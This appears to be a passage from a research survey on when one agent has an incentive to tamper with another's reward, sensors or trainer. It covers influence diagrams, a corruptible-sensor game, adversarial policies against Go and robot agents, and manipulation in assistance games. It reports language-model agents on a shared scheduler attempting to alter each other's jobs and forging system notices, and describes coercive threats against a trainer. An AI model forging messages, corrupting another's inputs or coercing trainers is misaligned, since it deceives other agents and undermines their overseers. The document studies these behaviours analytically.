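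In *signalling*, an agent knows something that bears on another agent's utility and chooses an action from which the other can infer it. The worker in the job market does this by going to university, if hard workers go more often than lazy ones. In *revealing-denying*, an agent controls how much another agent finds out, for instance by switching on a lamp in a corridor that the other watches. The first agent need not know what is in the corridor. Both work through what the other agent knows, so they bear mainly on the observation channel.

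Pfeffer and Gal asked when an agent has reason to care about a decision. Antos and Pfeffer call a decision "motivated" if, given some information the agent might have, two of its actions lead to different expected utilities. Pfeffer and Gal proved that every motivated decision is part of at least one of the four patterns, provided that all agents use "well-distinguishing" strategies. Under such a strategy, an agent's action does not depend on information that is irrelevant to the decision. They also proved, as a partial converse, that wherever one of the patterns holds, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the decision motivated.

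The theorem's restriction to well-distinguishing strategies excludes some real possibilities. Suppose M can turn on a red lamp that T sees. The lamp affects nobody's payoff and reveals nothing about the world. T receives the same reward for A and B, and happens to play B when the lamp is on. M wants B, so M has a reason to turn on the lamp, although none of the four patterns holds. The theorem excludes this case because the lamp has no bearing on T's reward. The restriction matters little for finding equilibria, since Pfeffer and Gal showed that every game has a Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies. It matters more for a trained agent, which may have learned to respond to the lamp if the lamp happened to be on during training whenever B brought a high reward. M may therefore gain by influencing such an agent even when the diagram contains none of the patterns.

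The theorem also concerns a decision as a whole, and M can care about a decision because it wants to avoid tampering. Looking for the manipulation pattern is more informative, but whether M gains still depends on the numerical values. If tampering subtracted 3 instead of 1 from M's payoff and T saw its parameter, the graph and its three paths would be unchanged, but M would get 3 − 3 = 0 by tampering and 1 by leaving T alone.

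Antos and Pfeffer add the condition that a path counts only if the decisions along it also take part in a pattern, which is easy to miss when reading a diagram by eye. Their algorithm replaces each decision that takes part in no pattern with a random choice among its actions, and removes observations that cannot help any agent. It then repeats the search, because one removal can break a pattern elsewhere. They prove that the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Any equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original if the replaced decisions are made at random.

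M can therefore steer T by tampering with T's reward only if T's action affects that reward. Otherwise, T has no reason to prefer B to A, however M edits the reward function. The condition also applies when M alters the reward of a dispatcher who gives T its orders. The dispatcher and T must then each have a reward that depends on their own actions.

### Two definitions of a manipulation incentive

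Ward built his 2021 definition on the manipulation pattern. M has a manipulation incentive over T if the diagram contains both of these paths, where $D_M$ and $D_T$ are the two decisions and $R_M$ and $R_T$ the two rewards:

$$D_M \dashrightarrow D_T \rightarrow R_M \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_M \rightarrow R_T.$$

Antos and Pfeffer's test requires that the path to $R_T$ avoid T's decision. Ward doesn't state this restriction, but he presents his definition as equivalent to the pattern. The restriction is needed because T's action usually affects T's reward. Without it, almost any influence on T's action would count as manipulation.

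This definition refers only to the graph, so an agent has an "incentive" if some set of payoffs could create one. M therefore has an incentive even in the version where tampering carries a penalty of 3 and would leave M worse off.

In 2022, Ward and colleagues adopted a definition that starts from a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, M has an "influence incentive" over a variable if the variable would have been different had M played a non-optimal policy, whichever optimal responses the other agents chose. This covers both variables that M wants to change and those it changes as a side effect. An influence incentive over T's action is a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves T with lower utility, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves T with higher utility.

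Each definition covers some cases that the other excludes. Suppose M's lorry, taking its best route, blocks a street and forces T to take a slow detour, which makes no difference to M. The 2022 definition counts this as manipulation because M's policy changed T's action and left T worse off. The 2021 definition does not, because no path leads from T's decision to M's reward. A bonus for night work, however, satisfies the 2021 definition, but the 2022 definition excludes it if the worker is glad to have it.

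Under the harm condition, whether M has a manipulation incentive can depend on whether harm to T is measured by received or intended reward. In the version of the game where T sees its parameter, M tampers and T plays B. T would have played A without tampering, so M has an influence incentive over T's action. T receives a reward of 1 in either case, so it is no worse off by received reward, and M has no manipulation incentive. But the designer intended a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, so tampering lowers T's intended reward from 1 to 0, and by this measure M has a manipulation incentive.

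If M's edit also raised the reward for playing B from 1 to 5, M would even have a cooperation incentive as measured by received reward, although T's owner would lose just as much.

To capture this loss, "lower utility" has to refer to the intended reward, as it does in the setting that Ward and colleagues consider. There, each person shares a reward function with an assistant, and the person knows the function while the assistant has to infer it. M can mislead the assistant about the function, but this doesn't change the function used to judge the outcome under the definition. If the diagram instead includes a reward function that M can rewrite, T's utility node records the altered reward. The modeller then has to add a separate node for what T's principal gets, calculated with the original parameters.

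When T can't see its parameter, the 2022 definition, read literally, implies, oddly, that M has an influence incentive over T's action at an equilibrium where M does not tamper. T plays A at this equilibrium, but its optimal response would have been B if M had tampered. By the intended reward, this is even a cooperation incentive, although M has done nothing. This happens because the definition lets T choose a new policy when we imagine M acting differently, while the equilibrium condition holds T's policy fixed when we ask whether M could do better. An account of tampering has to distinguish these two comparisons.

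### Mechanised diagrams

Hammond and colleagues call a diagram "mechanised" when it includes the nodes they add for decision rules, probabilities and payoffs. Such a diagram represents both comparisons in one graph. In the parameter game, $\Pi_M$ and $\Pi_T$ are the two agents' decision rules. The node $\Theta_P$ fixes how the parameter responds to M, and $\Theta_{U^M}$ and $\Theta_{U^T}$ fix how each agent's payoff depends on what happens.

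Suppose again that T does not see the parameter. T's best policy depends on whether M tampers, on how tampering changes the parameter, and on T's own payoffs. Arrows therefore run to $\Pi_T$ from $\Pi_M$, $\Theta_P$ and $\Theta_{U^T}$. M's payoffs have no arrow to $\Pi_T$, because T doesn't need to know them once it knows what M does. The ordinary diagram of this version contains no path from M's decision to T's. The mechanised one does contain a route from M's policy to M's utility:

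$$\Pi_M \rightarrow \Pi_T \rightarrow D_T \rightarrow U^M.$$

Whether M can use this route depends on when T's policy becomes fixed. Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention in a game. In a post-policy intervention, the agents have already settled on their policies and do not adjust them, so one solves the original game and then alters the outcome. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents learn of the change first and choose their policies in response, so one alters the game and then solves it.

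Forcing M to tamper lowers its payoff from 1 to 0 if T has already settled on A, but raises it to 2 if T responds to M's new policy, because T then plays B. If M commits to tampering before T trains, this has the same effect as a pre-policy intervention on M's decision rule.

Hammond and colleagues make a similar comparison in the job market. Suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university at random, and the firm knows this before it chooses its hiring policy. A degree is then unrelated to how hard somebody works, so the firm hires everyone. University lowers a worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, so the average expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm had kept an old policy of hiring only graduates, half the workers would get no job and the average would be ½ × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75.

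Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction concerns what agents know when they choose their policies, not the order of moves. A learning agent can have this knowledge without explicit awareness, because training under the altered reward changes T's policy just as being told about the alteration would, provided that training finds the best response. If training ends early and T plays B only with probability $p$, M gets $2p$ by tampering, so M benefits from tampering only when $p$ exceeds one half. The framework can accommodate such agents because the modeller specifies how each agent chooses its policy, and can replace the exact best response with a rule under which an agent accepts any policy close enough to the best.

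Mechanised diagrams also explain the extra equilibrium in the version where T sees its parameter. For agents that play best responses, Hammond and colleagues give an exact graphical test of which nodes matter to a decision rule. Take agent $i$'s decision $D$, the information $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ available when $i$ makes it, and the part $U^i_D$ of $i$'s utility that $D$ can affect. The node $\mathsf{M}_V$, which governs variable $V$, is relevant to the rule for $D$ if and only if

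$$\mathsf{M}_V \not\perp U^i_D \mid D, \mathbf{Pa}_D \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathsf{M}_V \not\perp \mathbf{Pa}_D.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means that the graph permits a statistical dependence, given the variables after the bar. The test uses the graph as it is before any arrows are drawn between the added nodes. If the left condition holds, the agent can learn something about its prospects from knowing $V$'s mechanism, beyond what its action and information already reveal. If the right condition holds, the mechanism can change how likely the agent is to receive each piece of information.

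When T sees its parameter, M's policy fails the condition on the left, because T can learn everything it needs from the parameter. M's policy meets the condition on the right, because it determines how often the parameter is B. If the parameter is never B, all of T's plans for that case are equally good for T, including a plan to ignore the change. That plan is the empty threat that supports the equilibrium without tampering. Subgame perfection requires a sensible plan for every case, so only the condition on the left remains and the arrow from $\Pi_M$ to $\Pi_T$ disappears. One can then work out T's policy before M's, just as one can work out Bob's policy in the story of the poisoned tree without knowing Alice's.

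M could also influence T by changing the reward of a third agent whose behaviour T responds to. In a model of the British home insurance market, Hammond and colleagues study a ban on charging new and existing customers different prices. With the ban alone, two competing insurers charge £288 and £250. If the regulator also removes the customers' cost of switching insurer, both charge £224. Removing that cost changes only the customers' payoffs, but the insurers cut their prices because they expect the customers to behave differently.

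### Is there a graphical test for several agents?

With one agent and one decision, a directed path is an exact test for whether a graph permits a control incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* announced a second part that would extend its criteria to several actions and agents. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which examined control incentives and incentives to respond to a variable, again described the existing exact criteria as applying to diagrams with a single decision. In 2023 Hammond and colleagues still described work on incentives as limited to one agent making one decision. Their priority was to extend it to several agents, which they called "by no means trivial".

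They give two reasons, and the parameter game illustrates both. The first is that a game can have several equilibria, so one has to decide whether an incentive must exist in all of them or only in some. When T sees its parameter, M tampers in one Nash equilibrium and not in another, although the graph and the numbers are the same. The second is that an agent in a game can lose if others know what it has learned, whereas someone who decides alone can never lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. Letting T see its parameter doesn't lower the reward T receives, but T's owner loses 1 because M then has a reason to tamper.

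With several agents, a missing path doesn't rule out an incentive either, as the Escape Room and the version with commitment both show.

One workaround is to fix every decision except one and apply the single-agent test to what remains. Hammond and colleagues do this for an assistance game, in which a robot learns what a person wants by watching her. They treat all but one of the robot's decisions as fixed. Under the test, the robot may have incentives to respond to the person's action, which carries information about her preferences, and to influence the next state of the world. Applied to tampering, this procedure shows what M could gain when T's policy no longer changes, but it misses any gain that depends on T learning a new policy.

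More recent work extends the theory of causal games in other directions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete characterisation of causal interventions in games, but it covers the effects of interventions, not who would gain by making them. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani write that little research has examined causality where several agents act strategically. To trace what each strategic choice causes, they provide a systematic way to turn a causal model into a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) uses multi-agent diagrams to study deterrence, representing an adversary's choice of whether to launch an aggressive operation as the decision of a second agent with its own utility.

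An exact graphical criterion for tampering incentives among several agents therefore still seems to be missing. The existing results support a weaker test, which is an inference from them and not a published theorem. The test looks in the mechanised diagram for a chain of relevance arrows to T's decision rule from whatever M would alter, including M's own policy if M can commit to it. It also looks for an ordinary path from M's decision to T's decision. If the diagram has neither, T's best policies and observations stay the same. Unless T happens to switch between equally good policies, its behaviour does not change, and M has nothing to gain through it. If the diagram has either, determining whether M gains requires the payoffs, an assumption about how T chooses or learns its policy, and in some games a choice among equilibria.

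## Changing what another agent observes

If M cannot reach T's reward function, it may still be able to reach T's cameras, messages or logs. Like editing a reward parameter, tampering with these can benefit M by changing what T does. How and when T's behaviour changes depends on which part of T uses the observation.

### Misleading a policy and mistraining it

Everitt and colleagues write $O^A_t$ for the observation an agent's policy receives and $O^R_t$ for the one its reward function receives. The two may come from different sensors. For example, a delivery robot might steer by its own camera, while its reward function uses parcel counts from a scanner at the depot.

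If M corrupts the input to T's policy, T immediately acts on the corrupted input. For example, a fake image of a roadblock makes the robot turn around. The effect usually ends when the corruption does, because the policy has not changed.

If M corrupts the input to T's reward function, T receives reward for things that did not happen. As with an edited reward function, this changes T's behaviour only if T is still in training or responds to its rewards as it acts. T keeps a policy learned from false rewards after M stops corrupting the input, until further training corrects it.

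Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, on which 60% of its deliveries succeed, or route B, on which none do. Its reward function gives 1 for each parcel that a scanner registers. Another agent, M, wants the robot to take route B and can make the scanner register parcels that never arrived. If M does this after more than 60% of the trips on route B, the robot gets more reward on that route on average and learns to prefer it. M can stop once training ends. To keep the robot on route B by corrupting its camera instead, M would have to fake a roadblock on route A before every trip.

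One sensor can feed both the policy and the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. If another agent sent the false position, the policy would stop the car in the wrong place. A reward function that read the same receiver would reward the stop, and further training would reinforce the mistake. The same can happen with belief-based rewards, which score an agent's own estimate of the state, because a false observation distorts that estimate.

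### The missing brake

An agent that needs a sensor for its own decisions has a reason not to corrupt it. M doesn't have this reason when the sensor belongs to T, because the corrupted readings harm T's decisions and not M's. For example, M can tamper with T's camera so that T drives into a wall, while M uses its own camera to avoid the wall.

M may want to make T's observations more informative, less informative, or misleading in a particular direction, depending on what T would do in each case. The result that an agent would only want to make observations more informative doesn't apply here, because it covers observations that affect the agent's utility only through its own later actions, and T's observations affect M's utility through T's actions.

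M regains some of its incentive not to tamper if it learns from T. Suppose T scouts ahead and reports what it sees, and M plans its route from the reports. If M replaces T's camera feed with an old recording, the reports become useless to M as well. M then benefits from tampering only if it gains more from T's changed behaviour than it loses from the lost reports and the tampering itself.

But M can correct for changes it made itself. If it shifts all of T's position readings by 10 metres, it can subtract 10 metres from each report to recover the original reading. M's reliance on T's reports therefore deters it only from corruption that destroys information it cannot recover or get elsewhere.

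### A game with a corruptible sensor

A second constructed game shows how far T's distrust can limit M when the brake is missing. The state is A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. T chooses between actions A and B and receives 1 if its action matches the state. T cannot see the state but has a sensor that displays it. M sees the state and can make the sensor read B. M receives 3 if T plays B and 1 if T plays A, minus 1 if M tampers with the sensor. For example, state A might mean that a tunnel is clear and state B that it is blocked, with M gaining whenever T stays out.

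M never tampers in state B, because the sensor reads B already. The interesting choice comes in state A.

Suppose first that T always trusts the sensor. In state A, M gets 3 − 1 = 2 by tampering and 1 by leaving the sensor alone, so it tampers every time. The sensor then reads B in both states and T always plays B, which is right only 30% of the time. M earns

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 = 2.3.$$

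T could do better by ignoring the sensor and always playing A, which is right 70% of the time. But if T ignored the sensor, M would stop corrupting it, since doing so would only lower M's payoff, and the readings would be worth trusting again. T therefore cannot always trust or always ignore the sensor in a Nash equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both agents randomise.

Let $t$ be the probability that M tampers in state A. An A reading can only occur in state A, so T plays A when it sees one. A B reading is true with probability

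$$P(\text{state B} \mid \text{sensor reads B}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7t}.$$

T is willing to randomise after a B reading only if this probability is one half. That requires $0.7t = 0.3$, so $t = 3/7$.

Let $b$ be the probability that T plays B when it sees a B reading. In state A, M expects a payoff of $3b + (1-b) - 1 = 2b$ if it tampers and 1 if it does not. M is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so $b = 1/2$.

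The sensor reads A with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4, and T is then always right. It reads B with probability 0.6, and T is then right half the time. Overall T is right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, no better than with no sensor at all. M expects 1 in state A whether or not it tampers. In state B it gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2. Its expected payoff is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.3.$$

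If tampering were impossible, T would trust every reading and be right every time, and M's expected payoff would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. The ability to tamper therefore lowers M's expected payoff by 0.3. The loss comes from state B, where T now disbelieves half of the true readings that would have led it to do what M wants. In state A, M's gain from occasional successful deception only just offsets the payoff M gives up to tamper.

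M can therefore gain by giving up the ability to tamper, as long as T knows M has done so. M has to do this irreversibly, for example by letting T's owner lock the sensor, which benefits both agents. A promise wouldn't be enough, because if T believed it, M would earn 2 instead of 1 in state A by breaking it.

| Situation | T is right | M earns |
|---|---|---|
| T has no sensor | 70% | 1.0 |
| M can tamper and T responds as in equilibrium | 70% | 1.3 |
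| M cannot tamper | 100% | 1.6 |
| M can tamper and T trusts every reading | 30% | 2.3 |

M would earn more than 1.6 if it could commit to a limited rate of tampering. At any rate $t$ just below 3/7, a B reading is slightly more likely to be true than false, so T acts on it every time. M then earns $0.7(1+t) + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6 + 0.7t$, which approaches 1.9 as $t$ approaches 3/7. Economists study such commitments as Bayesian persuasion. This commitment is harder to arrange than a lock, because T has to be sure that M will keep to a rate it would like to exceed.

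For any cost $c$ between 0 and 2, T must believe a B reading with probability $c/2$ to keep M indifferent, and M earns $1 + 0.3c$, so a lower cost leaves M worse off. A fine that raises the cost from 1 to 1.5 makes T believe B readings more often, but M tampers just as often as before, because the rate that keeps T indifferent is 3/7 at either cost. T is still right 70% of the time. M stops tampering altogether only if the cost is above 2.

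These results assume that T knows M's payoffs or has learned from experience how often the sensor misleads it. A policy that was trained with an untampered sensor and then stopped learning behaves like the trusting T, so M loses nothing by tampering whenever it can.

### Misleading with true statements

M can sometimes influence another agent without giving it a false reading. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a player who influences another by choosing which true facts about its own future moves to reveal.

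In their simplest example, T moves left or right, and M then picks one of two outcomes on that side. The left side is worth 0 or 2 to T, and the right side 1 or 3. T does not know how M will choose, so it picks the side with the better worst case (a maximin rule). The right side guarantees 1 and the left side guarantees 0, so T goes right. M then picks the outcome that is better for itself, which gives 3 to T and 2 to M.

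Now suppose M truthfully commits in advance to choosing the outcome worth 2 to T if T goes left. Going left now guarantees T a payoff of 2, so T goes left and M gets 3. The commitment raises T's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

T loses because M did not also reveal that, if T went right, M would choose the outcome worth 3 to T. If T had known this, it would have gone right.

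Longer games give M more opportunities to do this. Artemov and Prud'homme consider games in which each player makes $n$ two-way choices, so there are $4^n$ possible outcomes. An outcome is "inducible" if T, knowing all of M's moves on the path to it, would find that each of its own moves on that path has a better worst case than the alternative. They prove that M can bring about any inducible outcome with at most $n$ true disclosures. If each player makes ten choices, for example, M needs at most ten disclosures, although the game has over a million possible outcomes.

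Many outcomes fail this test. If we swap the two left-hand payoffs in the simple example, M's commitment leaves T's worst case on the left at 0, and T still goes right. In an example with 16 outcomes, worth 0 to 15 to T in order, M can induce only the outcomes worth 10, 11, 14 and 15. T could guarantee itself 10 in that game without any disclosures, so M's selective but truthful disclosures never push T below 10. A false sensor can push a trusting T below the payoff it could guarantee itself. In the sensor game, a trusting T earns 0.3 on average, although it could secure 0.7 by ignoring the readings.

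The effect also depends on T's caution. If T knew M's payoffs in the simple example, it could predict M's choice on each side and would go right whatever M disclosed. Artemov and Prud'homme suggest that similar effects may arise under other decision rules, but they prove their result only for the maximin rule.

Selective disclosure is not tampering if the rules let M decide what to reveal, because every message T receives is accurate. As in the revealing-denying pattern, M gains by controlling what T finds out. A sensor that nobody can falsify does not protect T against selective disclosure.

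### Opponents that learn to confuse their victims

Experiments with trained policies show how much M can gain from a T that no longer adapts. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) includes an early demonstration with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play, in which agents train against versions of each other, for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding wins and penalizing losses and draws.

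The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost its balance although the blocker had not touched it. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

To test whether the blocker won by influencing what the runner saw, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the fallen blocker, but blinding it against a normal blocker raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Like the trusting T in the sensor game, the runner did better against the fallen blocker with no information about it. Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an ideal Bayesian agent, for which extra information never has negative value.

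Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the learned positions worked by exploiting something specific in the runner's policy, not just by being odd. In a sumo game, falling over means losing, so the learned opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims it won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. The method did much worse in a version of the game with four-legged robots, where the victim saw fewer numbers describing its opponent's position.

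Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against a mixture of the new blocker and a normal one. The new blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

The blocker received the ordinary reward for winning. Because one side's win was the other's loss, that reward was enough to give it an incentive to confuse the runner. Freezing the runner also mattered, because it made T a predictable part of M's environment and meant that T would not later come to distrust M. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems often validate a model and then freeze it.

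However, the blocker did not tamper with the runner's observation channel. The runner received its opponent's true joint positions and responded to them badly, so better sensors would not have helped. The result does not show that a learning agent would find and corrupt a sensor.

The board game Go is a clearer example because both players see the whole board, so neither can falsify what the other observes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well themselves. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help.

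Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training against the defended program brought it back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. In the second, attacker and defender trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's training computation, still won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search. The third defence, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another, did not remove the weakness either.

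In the sensor game, T protects itself by discounting one kind of reading, but the Go programs had to discount a whole family of positions. Tseng and colleagues found that what the programs learned from one variant of these positions did not carry over smoothly to the next, although humans find the variants about equally easy to handle. Continued learning may therefore protect T less than the equilibrium calculation suggests. However, the Go attackers could practise for long periods against a frozen copy of the victim and query its network. An agent that meets T only in ordinary use has far less opportunity to find such weaknesses.

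M does not have to be T's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that took no part in the victims' task and influenced them only through the shared environment. The victims' policies stayed fixed. The bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Because the researchers rewarded the bystanders for damaging and delaying the victims, the result shows how much a bystander can influence other agents, but not that a bystander with its own goals would have an incentive to do so.

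In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied an agent with a more ordinary motive for misleading others, self-interest. They first trained a team of agents to cooperate on tasks such as covering the cells of a grid, with each agent sending encoded observations to its neighbours. They then replaced one agent with another that maximised only its own reward, and trained it while keeping the other agents' policies fixed. The new agent learned to send messages that steered the others to its advantage, and it significantly outperformed them.

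This agent received no reward for harming the team. Blumenkamp and Prorok found that manipulative messages emerged when agents drew their rewards from a limited pool or competed for resources, so an agent indifferent to the others could gain by misleading them. This case fits the definition of tampering better than the robot and Go experiments do, because the team had learned to rely on a stable relationship between messages and what the sender saw, and the newcomer broke it.

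The training method gave the newcomer unusual help, though. Its update rule was

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right].$$

Here $\theta^n$ denotes the newcomer's adjustable parameters, $\pi^j(a^j \mid z)$ is the probability of agent $j$'s action given everyone's observations $z$, and $A^n(s)$ is how much better than expected things went for the newcomer in state $s$. The sum runs over all the agents, so the rule calculates how a small change in the newcomer's messages would change what every other agent does, and favours changes that help the newcomer. A learner that adjusts only its own action probabilities has to discover this influence by trial and error.

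### Language-model agents on a shared queue

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* provides evidence from language-model agents that had not been trained or instructed to mislead each other in that setting. The paper is mainly about whether models show consideration for one another, but one experiment also recorded attempts to cheat.

Two agents shared two graphics processors through Slurm, a program that schedules computing jobs, until a fixed cutoff. One agent, the incumbent, already had six jobs of about 18 minutes each in the queue, enough to fill nearly all the available time. The other, the newcomer, had six jobs of about 3 minutes each and could finish none unless the incumbent gave up a place. The agents could message each other. Their instructions were to act as the situation called for, with no mention of cooperation or competition. The researchers tested five models in both roles,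 with 20 runs for each pairing, for a total of 500 runs and 1,000 agents.

The newcomer stood to gain a lot if the incumbent changed its behaviour. With four of the five models, newcomers asked for help in at least 86% of their runs, and on average incumbents gave up about 22% of their jobs. Besides the agents' 153 blocked attempts to modify each other's jobs, the researchers found ten messages in which agents imitated system notices and told the incumbent to cancel its own jobs.

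Only the forged notices were attempts to change what another agent observed. Modifying the incumbent's jobs would have freed a processor without changing the incumbent's beliefs. The forged notices could benefit the newcomer only if the incumbent believed them and acted on them. Under the earlier condition $g\,\Delta > c$, even a small chance $\Delta$ of being believed could make a forged message worthwhile, because the newcomer's possible gain $g$ was large and the experiment attached no stated penalty to forgery.

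All ten forged notices came from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the newcomer's role. The same model made 222 of the 273 recorded attempts at cheating of any kind, including attempts to alter how an agent's own jobs ran. It tried to cheat in 61% of its runs as the newcomer and in 18% of its runs as the incumbent. No other model tried in more than 11% of its runs in either role. Every model cheated more often as the newcomer, which suggests that need had an effect, but models in the same role differed widely, so the situation alone does not determine the behaviour.

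The researchers defined the category of forged system messages only after reading these transcripts, so the count still needs confirmation on new data. The agents also had no numerical reward in the experiment. The transcripts show what the agents tried to do, but not whether forging a notice was their best policy or whether earlier training had taught them that such tricks work. Similarly, the blocked attempts show that some agents would try to alter another agent's jobs, but not what they would have done with working access.

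There is also little sign that deception helped the newcomers. In the runs that passed the researchers' checks for tampering, incumbents gave up 27.6% of their jobs to Gemini newcomers and 27.5% to GPT-5.5 newcomers, which cheated far less. Ten messages are too few to change such an average much.

The incumbents generally recognised the forged notices, which arrived through the chat server under the newcomer's name. They could also check claims against the scheduler's records, which the newcomer could not alter. One incumbent that had rejected several invented reports of hardware failures later lost a job to a real failure, which it accepted as genuine because the scheduler had reported it.

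## Manipulating the people who train another agent

An assistant that learns its reward from a person usually has no independent record to check, unlike the agents on the shared queue. It has to rely on what the person says and does, so another agent can change the assistant's reward by influencing that person.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of such learning that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^A$, and a fixed parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. She knows $\theta$, but the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities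 as it observes her actions. Because they share a reward, both gain when she teaches the assistant what she wants.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. They prove that the assistant does best in this last step by treating its average estimate of $\theta$ as the true value. Fifty of each are always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth $90\theta$ and 90 staples are worth $90(1-\theta)$. The assistant should therefore make only paperclips if its average estimate is above 5/9 and only staples if it is below 4/9.

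The person can therefore gain by choosing her two items for their effect on the assistant. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. If the assistant expects her to make whatever she values most, it can infer from two staples only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate of $\theta$ becomes 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the assistant makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

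*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) similarly describes the best strategies in such games as ones where the person chooses actions partly to convey information and the assistant interprets those actions as deliberate signals. Early studies used games with around ten possible rewards or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$. An assistant that treats a person's actions as deliberate signals also learns the wrong thing when somebody else has influenced those actions.

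### A second person and a second assistant

Ward's 2021 talk places two such pairs in one multi-agent influence diagram. M and T are now both assistants, and each has a trainer whose reward it shares and has to learn. With $H_T$ for T's trainer, M may have an incentive to manipulate her if the diagram contains the paths

$$D_M \dashrightarrow D_{H_T} \dashrightarrow D_T \rightarrow R_M \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_M \rightarrow R_T.$$

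Along the first path, M does something that T's trainer takes into account, such as making a threat. The trainer changes her feedback, T learns a different reward and acts on it, and T's action affects M's reward. Along the second path, M can also affect the reward that T and its trainer share.

M can set a reward parameter directly, but a trainer decides what feedback to give and has interests of her own, so M has to deceive her, incapacitate her, or make different feedback her best choice. In the condition $g\,\Delta > c$, $\Delta$ is now the probability that she changes her feedback multiplied by the probability that T then changes its action.

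Most earlier work on influence over reward learning concerns an assistant that influences its own trainer. Designers can try to stop a learner from influencing the reward it learns, but that restriction does not cover M, because M is not the one learning T's reward.

The two-assistant case also differs from one in which several people share an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, which gives each person a reason to misstate her preferences. People in this game show their preferences by choosing among options that give them payoffs, so a misleading choice means giving up some payoff, which reduces the incentive to mislead. T's trainer, by contrast, wants T to understand her, and the pressure to mislead T comes from M.

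### The vaccine game

Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who use assistants to make vaccines during a pandemic. There are two types of vaccine, and the reward formula matches the one for office supplies:

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2.$$

Here $j$ is either M's team or T's team, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of type 1 and type 2 vaccines that the two assistants have made, and $\theta_j$ is the weight that team $j$'s trainer puts on type 1. Each trainer says which type she prefers, and each assistant then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. M can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines, in which case the best policy for T's trainer is to give in and provide no truthful feedback.

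Ward and colleagues do not work through the payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose $\theta_M = 0.8$ and $\theta_T = 0.2$, and neither assistant knows anything about its trainer's preferences before she speaks. M hears that its trainer prefers type 1 and makes 90 of that type. The outcome then depends on T.

| What happens | T makes | M's team gets | T's team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
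| T's trainer says she prefers type 2 | 90 of type 2 | 90 | 90 |
| T's trainer stays silent | 50 of each | 122 | 68 |
| T's trainer says type 1 and T believes her | 90 of type 1 | 144 | 36 |
| M destroys everything | any | 0 | 0 |

If T hears nothing, its average estimate of $\theta_T$ stays at one half. Ninety of one type would then be worth 45 on average, so T makes 50 of each. This gives M's team 32 more than it would get if T's trainer spoke, and T's team 22 less. T's trainer still prefers 68 to 0, so she stays silent.

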